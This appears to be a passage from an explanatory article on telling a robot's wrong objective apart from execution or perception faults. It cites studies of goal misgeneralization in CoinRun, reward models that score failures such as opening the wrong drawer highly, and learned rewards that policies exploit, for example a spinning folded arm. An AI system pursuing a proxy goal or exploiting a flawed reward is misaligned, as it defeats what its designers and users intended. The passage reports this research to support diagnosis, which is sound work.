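Indifference and inattention both produce high variance, so variance alone cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When learning from these, the software assumes a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

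The robot asks how to handle the laptop but never whether the laptop matters. Merker and colleagues suggest that future versions first ask whether it matters. Currently, the language model largely determines what could matter, so the robot may never ask about a preference that most people don't share.

They first tested the method on a simulated Jaco arm with four features: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. Simulated demonstrators neglected one or two of these in ten demonstrations and then provided up to five more. Asking about the flagged features generally recovered the true reward better than asking about random ones, and almost as well as a version given the neglected features in advance. A gap in the demonstrations doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When the demonstrators neglected only the height above the table, the learned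 reward was good from the start, because motions that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

Twelve people who knew the four goals then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed the motion it rated best, and in the third it named the neglected feature. Naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, measured as a share of the range of rewards among the test motions. Only asking for demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and showing a motion lowered it by 0.016.

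These differences depended on how the software weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all features equally, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question probably helped mainly by identifying for the software what the new demonstrations were about, rather than by leading people to give better ones.

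When the robot named a feature, people did respond. They controlled the other features less tightly, which suggests that they were concentrating on the named one. But some took the question about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far from the laptop as possible. The robot in the study always named the right feature, which a robot in use would not always do. Naming the feature did not measurably reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it.

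The condition in which the robot showed its motion is the most relevant to diagnosis. After watching the motion, participants often misidentified the neglected feature, even though they knew all four goals and only had to work out which was missing. Corrections can also mislead. For example, someone might push the arm to steady a slipping cup, and the software interprets the push as a preference about the route.

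### A correct reward that still trains the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

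Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than what is rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. During training, however, running to the right earned as much reward as looking for the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn. Unlike flipping the brick in the Lego case, which scored well on the reward as written, running past the coin scores badly.

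Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to work out what the agent had learned to pursue. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent could have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. To tell the two goals apart, they had to build a situation that the training had never included.

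Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares the probability that an agent pursuing a goal would take a given path, averaged over many possible goals, with the probability that a mechanism following an arbitrary rule would take it, averaged over many rules. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, one policy walked to the place where the goal used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck, the probability was 0.067. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, which would include a kitchen.

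The remedy is more varied training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, although it did not seek the coin out and would run straight past it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Someone who watched only one successful level would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had the wrong goal.

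The kitchen robot that learned to carry mugs to the left would fail in the same way if someone moved the rack. Its smooth motion would not rule out a perception error, because a robot that misjudged the rack's position would move just as smoothly. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, which in a robot would count as a perception error. Their contrast between competent and incompetent behaviour therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a misread scene.

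### Mistakes by the models that judge robots

Writing a reward for every task is slow, so engineers increasingly use a neural network to score the robot's attempts. This *reward model* takes the instruction and images of an attempt, and outputs a score. If the model gives high scores to a certain kind of failure, training on those scores can teach the robot to fail in that way.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. One part of the test uses 34 failed attempts. In some, the robot makes the right motions without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In others, it breaks a condition of the task, such as by using the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place. The model Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of these failures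 at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. The first two models differ by only one attempt, so the gap between them means little.

The models detect dropped objects more easily than misplaced ones. General-purpose vision-language models often lowered their estimate of progress after a drop, but they lowered it barely more often after a placement at the wrong destination than they did in general. A robot grasps, lifts and releases a misplaced mug just as it does a correctly delivered one, so a model has to compare the destination with the instruction to detect the error. In one recording, a robot that should have been putting books back knocked the shelf over. Five of nine models lowered their estimates, but two ended with a higher estimate than before the fall.

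A reward model can also overlook damage along the way. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that makes visible progress in moving an object but topples a bowl while doing it. Missing evidence causes further errors. None of the models that Liang and colleagues tested could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment, and many reported progress even when the view didn't show the task.

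Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used such scores to train a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, their initial policy did so in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training on scores from the reward model Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Only the reward differed, so it caused the extra failures.

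The explanation lies in what the scores compare. In the idealized case that Luo and colleagues analyse, training changes the probability of each attempt τ from p(τ) to

p′(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ)

where R(τ) is the attempt's score and λ sets how closely the policy has to stay to its starting point. With weak training pressure, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common. Most of the initial policy's attempts achieved little and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer scored well above the average, as did opening the right one.

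The usual checks miss this. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Robometer also did fairly well in the survey by Liang and colleagues, where it scored 9% of the 34 failures like successes. A low error rate on a fixed set of videos is not enough, because training makes the high-scoring errors more common.

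The effect carried over to a real Franka arm. Policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record. Clearer instructions or a recalibrated camera would not change the scores, although an observer would probably conclude that the robot had misunderstood the word "middle" or aimed too high. Luo and colleagues instead re-rendered each simulated attempt before scoring it, returning objects not named in the instruction to their original positions. Opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress, and policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm.

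### Misjudging what the robot can do

A reward can also fail because the person who wrote it has false beliefs about the robot or its surroundings. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, base their definition of misspecification on this idea. They start from the person's expectations, which limit how often the robot should be in certain states. For example, the person might expect the mug never to be on the floor.

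A person accepts a reward function if, in the world as they picture it, every policy they think the robot might choose under it would meet all their expectations. That reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot's real situation violates any of those expectations. The same reward can therefore be right for one robot and wrong for another.

Mechergui and Sreedharan then prove that in some cases every reward the person would accept is misspecified. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has them the wrong way round. Any reward that seems right to the person therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch. From outside, it looks as if the robot, rather than the person, has confused the switches.

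The example depends on rewarding actions rather than outcomes. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to actions taken in particular states, and the robot can't act once it has reached either end state, so only the switch presses can be rewarded. Rewarding the robot for being in the safe state would avoid this particular mix-up, because that reward would lead it to press the right switch in reality and would also seem right to the person.

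It would not help with outcomes that the person never considered. Suppose someone rewards the kitchen robot for getting mugs into the rack quickly, believing that the arm can only move slowly. If the arm is in fact fast, it may sling the mugs into the rack and chip them. The controller is following the commanded path exactly, although the failure looks like poor motion control. The person left out a penalty for rough handling because it seemed impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot work out which expectations could have led the person to choose a reward, then ask the person about them. They tested this on standard planning problems in software, not on physical robots.

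### A weak grip caused by the reward

In most of these cases the arm and gripper work well, but the robot pursues the wrong goal. A reward can also make the movement itself fail. Suppose the designer of the kitchen robot rewards it for each mug that reaches the rack and subtracts a little for grip force, so that it won't crack thin glasses. Popov and colleagues warn that rewards added to guide learning typically change which behaviour is best, and a penalty can do the same. If the grip penalty is too large compared with the reward for a delivered mug, training settles on a light squeeze, even though some mugs then slip, such as a wet one that slides out of the fingers over the counter.

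The fingers close around the mug, but the mug slips in the gripper, and a force sensor shows that the grip was too weak. By the working definition, this is an execution error, because the mug would have reached the rack if the grip had held. The gripper can squeeze harder, and its motors deliver the force that the policy commands. The policy commands too little force because the reward penalizes a firm grip.

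The size of the penalty might also be reasonable. If the robot trained only on dry mugs, a light grip may have held them all, and the remedy would be to add wet mugs to the training. If it dropped wet mugs throughout training and still kept the light grip, the penalty is too large. Rubber fingertips would reduce slipping in both cases. But if someone then retrained the robot with the same oversized penalty, it would probably learn to squeeze more lightly, because the new fingertips could hold most mugs with less force.

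## Why one failed attempt can fit both diagnoses

Suppose the kitchen robot sets the mug down on the counter just beside the dish rack. It may have aimed for the counter and succeeded, or aimed for the rack and missed. Even if we knew what the robot does in every situation, we could not tell which explanation is right without assuming something about how well it pursues its objective.

### Any behaviour fits any objective

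In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this for a machine that tries to infer what a person wants, but the argument applies to robots too. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. A planner and a reward explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

The observer in their proof knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action, but assumes nothing about the planner. Every reward then fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway. If a robot leaves mugs on the counter, the possible explanations include:

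- a good planner with a reward for what the robot does, which is to leave mugs on the counter
- a perverse planner, which always picks the worst action, with a penalty for leaving mugs on the counter
- a fixed planner that leaves mugs on the counter whatever the reward, with no reward at all

The correct reward, for filling the rack, also fits the robot's behavior if the planner always stops short. More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. This problem is worse than that of incomplete demonstrations, where better demonstrations can supply what is missing.

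Strictly speaking, this scheme counts a stiff joint as part of the environment, because the planner only makes decisions. But someone who sees only where the mug ends up can't separate what the software commanded from what the arm did, so they have to treat the two as one.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three in the list. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only one more step to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three explanations are close to that minimum because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.

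Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize it also takes only a few lines of code, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is longer than the three in the list, because it has to describe the person's many biases in detail. They acknowledge that someone could design a programming language in which it is the shortest. The conjecture is less convincing for a robot with a short written reward and standard planning software. Even there, the sensible account would only tie with the other three on simplicity, since anyone with the planner and the reward can compute the policy and build the other three from it.

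### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions.

In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but combined with these different beliefs, both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, reading her code could show which explanation is true, if the variables mean what their names suggest. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only with assumptions about how she plays.

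Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what such assumptions contribute. They simulated demonstrators moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to random errors, and trained a network to infer both the rewards and how each one planned. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, but that alone is not enough to identify the rewards, because someone who always maximizes a reward behaves just like someone who always minimizes its opposite.

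They therefore added the assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal, by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner. Acting on the inferred rewards then earned 86% of the maximum reward on average, compared with about 3% without that first step. Another version dropped the assumption and instead used tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrators planned, and it earned 90%.

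It is risky to assume that a robot is near-optimal when it has just failed. If we assume the robot is good at achieving its objective, a mug on the counter means that its objective was to put the mug there, and we rule out a stiff joint as the explanation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a looser version, in which an agent can intend a result as long as its policy is close to the best one for reaching it, which allows for small flaws such as training that ended too early. But if a stiff joint stopped every delivery short of the rack, the robot would still look bad at filling the rack and very good at putting mugs on the counter.

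Tasks with a known objective suit robots better. An engineer can command the arm to move to a set of coordinates, see how well it does and use the result to interpret the failure with the mug. One such trial is not conclusive either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a single failure does not prove that an ability is missing, since a child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstood the question.

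A wrong assumption about the demonstrator can greatly reduce performance. When Shah and colleagues had the network assume perfectly optimal demonstrators, it earned 87% of the maximum if the demonstrators were optimal and under 9% if they sometimes chose at random. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that tiny errors in the assumed model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model came closer to the person's real behaviour.

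### Moving the rack

Given some assumptions, an engineer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a trial should change their mind. Suppose the only possible causes are a wrong objective, which is to leave the mug on the counter, and a stiff joint that stops the arm before it reaches the rack. From experience with similar robots, the engineer gives the wrong objective a probability of 0.3 and the reach fault 0.7. All the figures in this example are invented.

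Each cause would leave the mug on the counter with probability 0.9. After one such failure, the probability of a wrong objective is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

so the failure has changed nothing. Ten more failures with the rack in the same place would change nothing either, because both causes predict each of them equally well.

The engineer now moves the rack to within the arm's reduced reach. A robot that means to use the counter should still do so with probability 0.9. A robot with a stiff joint should now succeed, apart from occasional other mishaps, so its probability of leaving the mug on the counter drops to 0.1. If the mug lands on the counter again, the probability of a wrong objective becomes

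0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

If it lands in the rack, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05. These results also depend on the prior, so an engineer who had started at 0.1 would reach only 0.5 after the second counter placement.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. A robot with the right objective and a planner that always stops beside the rack would also leave the mug on the counter both times, and moving the rack again would never provide evidence against that explanation. The calculation reaches 0.79 only because the engineer left that planner off the list.

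### Choosing the next test

Moving the rack was a good test because the two causes predicted different results. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, give a general way to find such tests, which they developed for faulty electronic circuits. They measure uncertainty about the cause by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of cause i. Entropy is highest when all causes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. For each possible measurement, their program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result, averages these values by how likely the results are, and picks the measurement with the lowest average.

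The engineer's uncertainty, measured as entropy with base-2 logarithms, starts at 0.881 bits. After the rack is moved, the mug has a 0.34 probability of landing on the counter, which would leave 0.73 bits. If it lands in the rack, 0.27 bits would remain. On average, 0.425 bits would remain, so the test is expected to provide 0.456 bits of information. The table compares this test with two others. In the last one, a person uses remote control to steer the empty arm towards the rack's original place.

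| Test | Result | Probability if the objective is wrong | Probability if the joint is stiff | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Mug on the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Move the rack within reach | Mug on the counter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.456 bits |
| Steer the empty arm | Arm stops short | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.618 bits |

Having a person steer the arm is the most informative test because the person supplies the goal, so the robot's objective has no influence. But this test would not reveal a planner that stops short, because the person replaces the planner too.

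De Kleer and Williams look only one measurement ahead, because working out the best sequence takes too much computation. They suggest stopping when one cause reaches a probability of about 0.9, or higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. By that rule, the engineer could stop if the mug landed in the moved rack, but would need another test if it landed on the counter.

Their method assumes that all measurements take the same effort, that measuring does not affect the device, and that faults don't come and go. These assumptions often fail for robots. A trial can chip the mug, and a grip may slip only now and then.

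Robots can also choose their own tests. Hangl, Stabinger and Piater (2017), in *Autonomous Skill-centric Testing using Deep Learning*, planted bugs in the software of a real robot that could grasp an object, press a button and take an object from a person. In one case, they added a constant shift to the planner that guides the hand through space. The robot missed the object, and the first four functions it suspected were all working correctly. It kept grasping until pressing the button was likely to give more information. That skill does not use the shifted planner, and its success ruled out most of the suspected functions. After the robot tested taking an object from a person, only three remained, all involved in the faulty kind of planning.

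In another case, Hangl and colleagues made the software that locates objects always report the same position. The robot could not distinguish this fault from a planning fault, because none of its three skills used either the object-locating software or the planner without the other. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) similarly describes a method that chooses the robot's actions to reveal which part of its perception is faulty. Neither method includes a wrong objective among the possible causes.

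When no test can separate the causes, trying a repair may be the best option. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one arm and pushes a door with the other. The door opens only if the push exceeds a hidden force while the key is turned. If the key turns too late, the recording doesn't show whether the push would have been strong enough. Bonin and colleagues calculated that even the best possible reading of the robot's signals would allow only a guess.

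They then replayed 386 failed attempts with different corrections. Naming a single cause and trying one correction at a time repaired 211 of them within two tries. Correcting the visible problem first, then applying both corrections if the door stayed shut, repaired 297. Knowing the true cause repaired no more within two tries, although it repaired 289 on the first try, compared with 200. Both causes were execution errors. Repairing a wrong objective may require retraining, which makes trial and error much slower.

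### Consistent and scattered failures

A tempting shortcut is to treat consistent failure as a sign of a wrong objective and scattered failure as a sign of poor execution. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a similar idea to study errors in language models. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

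Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues interpret errors dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. They found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

That interpretation of bias fails for a robot. Suppose a miscalibrated camera places the rack ten centimetres left of its true position, and five mugs land 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 centimetres left of the correct slot. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 0.02, so almost all of the error is bias. Yet the robot was aiming for the rack every time. The shifted planner that Hangl and colleagues deliberately introduced would produce the same pattern.

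*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection for language models. It distinguishes bias caused by a lack of ability from bias caused by a tendency to do something else. It also notes that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly consistent, and one of the researchers agreed with this point in the discussion. The post applies the distinction to an experiment in which networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller networks had more bias, but they were worse at the task and showed no sign of pursuing another goal.

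Hägele and colleagues suggest splitting bias further into two parts, the average gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the intended one. This would separate a badly written reward from other causes, but a mislearned objective and a miscalibrated camera would both still fall into the first part.

Scattered failure is also an unreliable sign of poor execution. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right still got the coin when the coin was in its path, so its successes and failures looked scattered even though it behaved the same way throughout.

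Consistent failure is still useful for ruling out faults that come and go. If a slippery gripper drops half of all mugs, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If a wrong objective causes failure nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Five failures in a row are therefore about 19 times as likely with the wrong objective as with the slippery gripper. But they are just as likely with a stiff joint or a miscalibrated camera that also causes failure nine times in ten as they are with the wrong objective.

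Adding the camera to the earlier example lowers the probability of a wrong objective after the second trial from 0.79 to 0.54, if the camera fault also leaves the mug on the counter with probability 0.9 in each trial. Here the engineer starts with probabilities of 0.3 for a wrong objective, 0.5 for a stiff joint and 0.2 for a camera that misplaces the rack by the same distance wherever the rack stands. After the second trial, the probability is 0.36 for the camera fault and 0.10 for the stiff joint.

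To separate the two leading causes, the engineer could measure the rack's position by hand and enter it in place of the camera's estimate. The robot should now put the mug in the rack if the camera was at fault, but should still leave it on the counter if that was its objective. The original video may also help, because if the robot used the same camera to find the mug, a ten-centimetre error across the whole picture would probably have made it miss the mug.

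## Testing the reward function by comparing scores

Moving the rack and steering the arm both take new trials. An engineer who can read the robot's reward function can also learn from the failed attempt by comparing its score with that of a successful one, as with a planner's candidate plans.

### The helicopter test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, explains this test with an example from his own work on self-flying helicopters. Engineers build a simulator of the helicopter and choose a cost function, which works like a reward function except that lower is better. In the example, the cost is the squared distance between the helicopter's position x and the desired position:

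J(θ) = ‖x − x_desired‖²

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the controller. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches in the simulator for the θ with the lowest cost. Suppose the controller flies much worse than a human pilot when it uses the values the algorithm finds, θ_RL.

The controller would fly well if the simulator were accurate, the algorithm really minimized the cost, and minimizing the cost meant flying well. Since it flies badly, at least one of these assumptions is false. Guessing wrong can waste years. In a lecture transcript published by Stanford University, Ng warns that someone could spend six years and a PhD thesis on a better helicopter simulator that would not help if the fault lay elsewhere.

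The first step is to fly the controller in the simulator. If it flies well there but badly in reality, Ng suspects the simulator. The controller is the same both times, so the real helicopter must behave differently from the simulated one. The good simulated flight also counts in favour of the algorithm and the cost function, because together they produced a controller that flies well in the simulator, where it was trained. When a student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, Ng answered that quite often it was the simulator. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues mention an earlier controller for the same helicopter that flew in simulation but not in reality.

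This step assumes that the real machine works properly. A failing motor would also make an aircraft fly badly under a good controller, and a better simulator would not fix the motor. If a robot arm succeeds in simulation but fails in reality, the cause can therefore be an inaccurate simulator or an execution error, such as a worn gripper.

If the controller flies badly in simulation too, a human pilot flies the same manoeuvre and the engineer calculates the cost of both flights. Suppose the pilot's cost is lower:

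J(θ_human) < J(θ_RL)

If the pilot's flight has a lower cost than the controller's, the learning algorithm is at fault, because it was meant to minimise the cost and a lower one was possible. This holds only if the pilot and the controller face the same task and the controller is capable of flying like the pilot. Ng lets the pilot fly in the simulator or in reality, but a pilot in real wind has a harder job than a controller in still simulated air. Ng and colleagues used a small neural network as the controller and chose its connections by hand. If such a network is too simple for a manoeuvre, searching longer won't help, and the engineer needs a larger network.

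If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault, because it doesn't give the better flight a lower cost. Suppose the pilot drifts smoothly about 30 centimetres from the target, while the controller stays within 10 centimetres by jerking back and forth. If cost is measured by squared distance, the jerking gets the lower cost, and more training would only reinforce it. The cost function Ng and colleagues actually used for hovering also penalized speed and abrupt control movements.

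Someone has to judge whether the pilot flew better than the controller, because the cost function can't be used to decide that. The pilot doesn't always fly better. In tests, Ng and colleagues' learned controller hovered more steadily than a pilot whom the manufacturer had trained and licensed, so that pilot's flight couldn't have served as the better example.

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, extends the test to any system that searches for the highest-scoring output, such as a speech recognizer choosing among possible sentences. The better output used for comparison doesn't have to be the best possible one. Ng also recommends running the test on many failures and counting the results. If 95% of the failures point to the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

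### The same dropped mug under two penalties

The kitchen robot's grip penalty shows how the comparison works with numbers. Suppose the reward is 10 points for a mug in the rack, minus a penalty c for each newton of grip force F:

R = 10 − cF if the mug ends up in the rack, and R = −cF if it doesn't

A person steers the gripper by remote control, squeezes a wet mug with 12 newtons and puts it in the rack. The robot, acting on its own, squeezes with 4 newtons and drops the mug on the counter. These figures are invented.

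With a penalty of 0.5, the person's attempt scores 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 and the robot's scores −0.5 × 4 = −2. The reward function ranks the two attempts correctly, so the comparison does not refute it. The fault probably lies in optimization or execution. If the policy commanded only 4 newtons, training failed to find the better grip, perhaps because the robot never tried squeezing a wet mug harder. If the policy commanded 12 newtons and the fingers delivered 4, the fault is in execution.

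With a penalty of 1.5, the person's attempt scores 10 − 18 = −8 and the robot's scores −6, so dropping the mug now scores higher than delivering it. For a penalty of c, the two scores are equal when 10 − 12c = −4c, so the order reverses at c = 1.25.

The video is the same in both cases, and a force sensor in the fingers would read 4 newtons both times. The only difference is a number in the reward function. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this kind of fault misweighting, meaning the reward covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong.

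In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) built a similar case in a world small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly. An agent on a grid of 25 squares earns 10 points for reaching a goal eight steps away. If it falls into a pit four steps away, the attempt ends and the agent normally loses 10 points. Jueng replaced this penalty with a reward of 5 points in one experiment and 20 points in another. In both experiments, the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten training runs.

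When the pit gave 5 points, the goal was still the better choice. With a small penalty per step and later rewards discounted, the route to the goal was worth 6.38 points and the route to the pit about 4.0. The agent kept falling into the nearer pit before it could discover the goal, so the learning was at fault. When the pit gave 20 points, the route to it was worth 16.86, and the agent was maximizing its reward by going there. The pit becomes the better choice once it gives more than 7.774 points. Jueng admits to first mistaking the 5-point case for a fault in the reward.

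### Rewards learned from preferences

When a neural network has learned a reward from people's preferences, an engineer can't look up a penalty in it, but the comparison still works because the network outputs a score. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) applied the comparison to three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm.

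For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons between attempts, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the simulator's true reward. The second policy stood in for the human pilot. The table gives the results, with accuracy measured on comparisons not used in training.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward | Learned reward's scores for the two policies |
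|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. Tien and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding behaviour that the learned reward scored very highly, even though that behaviour was useless.

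The reaching arm folded up and spun fast, because speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the training attempts. In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes continued past it, behind the person's head. Most training attempts had approached from the front, so the network had learned that moving further in that direction was always better. Someone watching the spoon miss the mouth would probably suspect the camera calibration.

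The network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded arm that was spinning far above both. The accuracy figures did not reveal this error because the test comparisons involved the same kinds of attempts as the training comparisons. The comparison therefore has to include what the robot actually did when it failed. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's overall accuracy hid its wrong-drawer problem in the same way.

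In another feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from both the reward network and the policy. The robot succeeded in 4% of attempts, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded in 99% of attempts when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information had damaged the learned reward rather than the robot's ability to carry a spoon, even though the spills looked like unsteady movement.

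All of this took place in simulation, and the preferences came from the true reward rather than from people, whose preferences would contain mistakes. When Tien and colleagues added simulated mistakes and other noise, the policies got much worse while accuracy stayed high.

### Comparing more than two attempts

A reward can pass the comparison and still be wrong in another way. With a grip penalty of 1.0, the person's delivery scores −2 and the robot's drop scores −4, which is the right order, but leaving the mug in the sink scores 0. If 12 newtons is the lightest grip that holds a wet mug, a robot that maximized this reward perfectly would never pick one up. The same is true of any penalty above 10/12, or about 0.83, so the comparison does not reveal the fault for penalties between 0.83 and 1.25.

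Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score that covers many attempts at once, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares or ranks a set of attempts, the reward function scores the same attempts, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

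The table applies this test to the mug, assuming that the owner most wants it in the rack and would rather it were left in the sink than dropped.

| Penalty per newton | Delivered at 12 N | Left in the sink | Dropped at 4 N | Delivery compared with drop | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | −2 | Reward not refuted | 1 |
| 1.0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | Reward not refuted | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | −8 | 0 | −6 | Reward wrong | −0.33 |

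The coefficient counts disagreements without weighting them by importance. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. This is the only disagreement among six pairs, so the coefficient is still a respectable 0.67.

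Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 attempts in a small grid world, where an agent has to find food and water, and chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, 65% of their choices were the one that trained better policies, and more than half of the practitioners did no better than chance. The share was 93% when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

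So even specialists often can't tell from reading a reward function what behaviour it will produce. However, the study made the task fairly easy. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no errors of judgement, and the comparison of completion times left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

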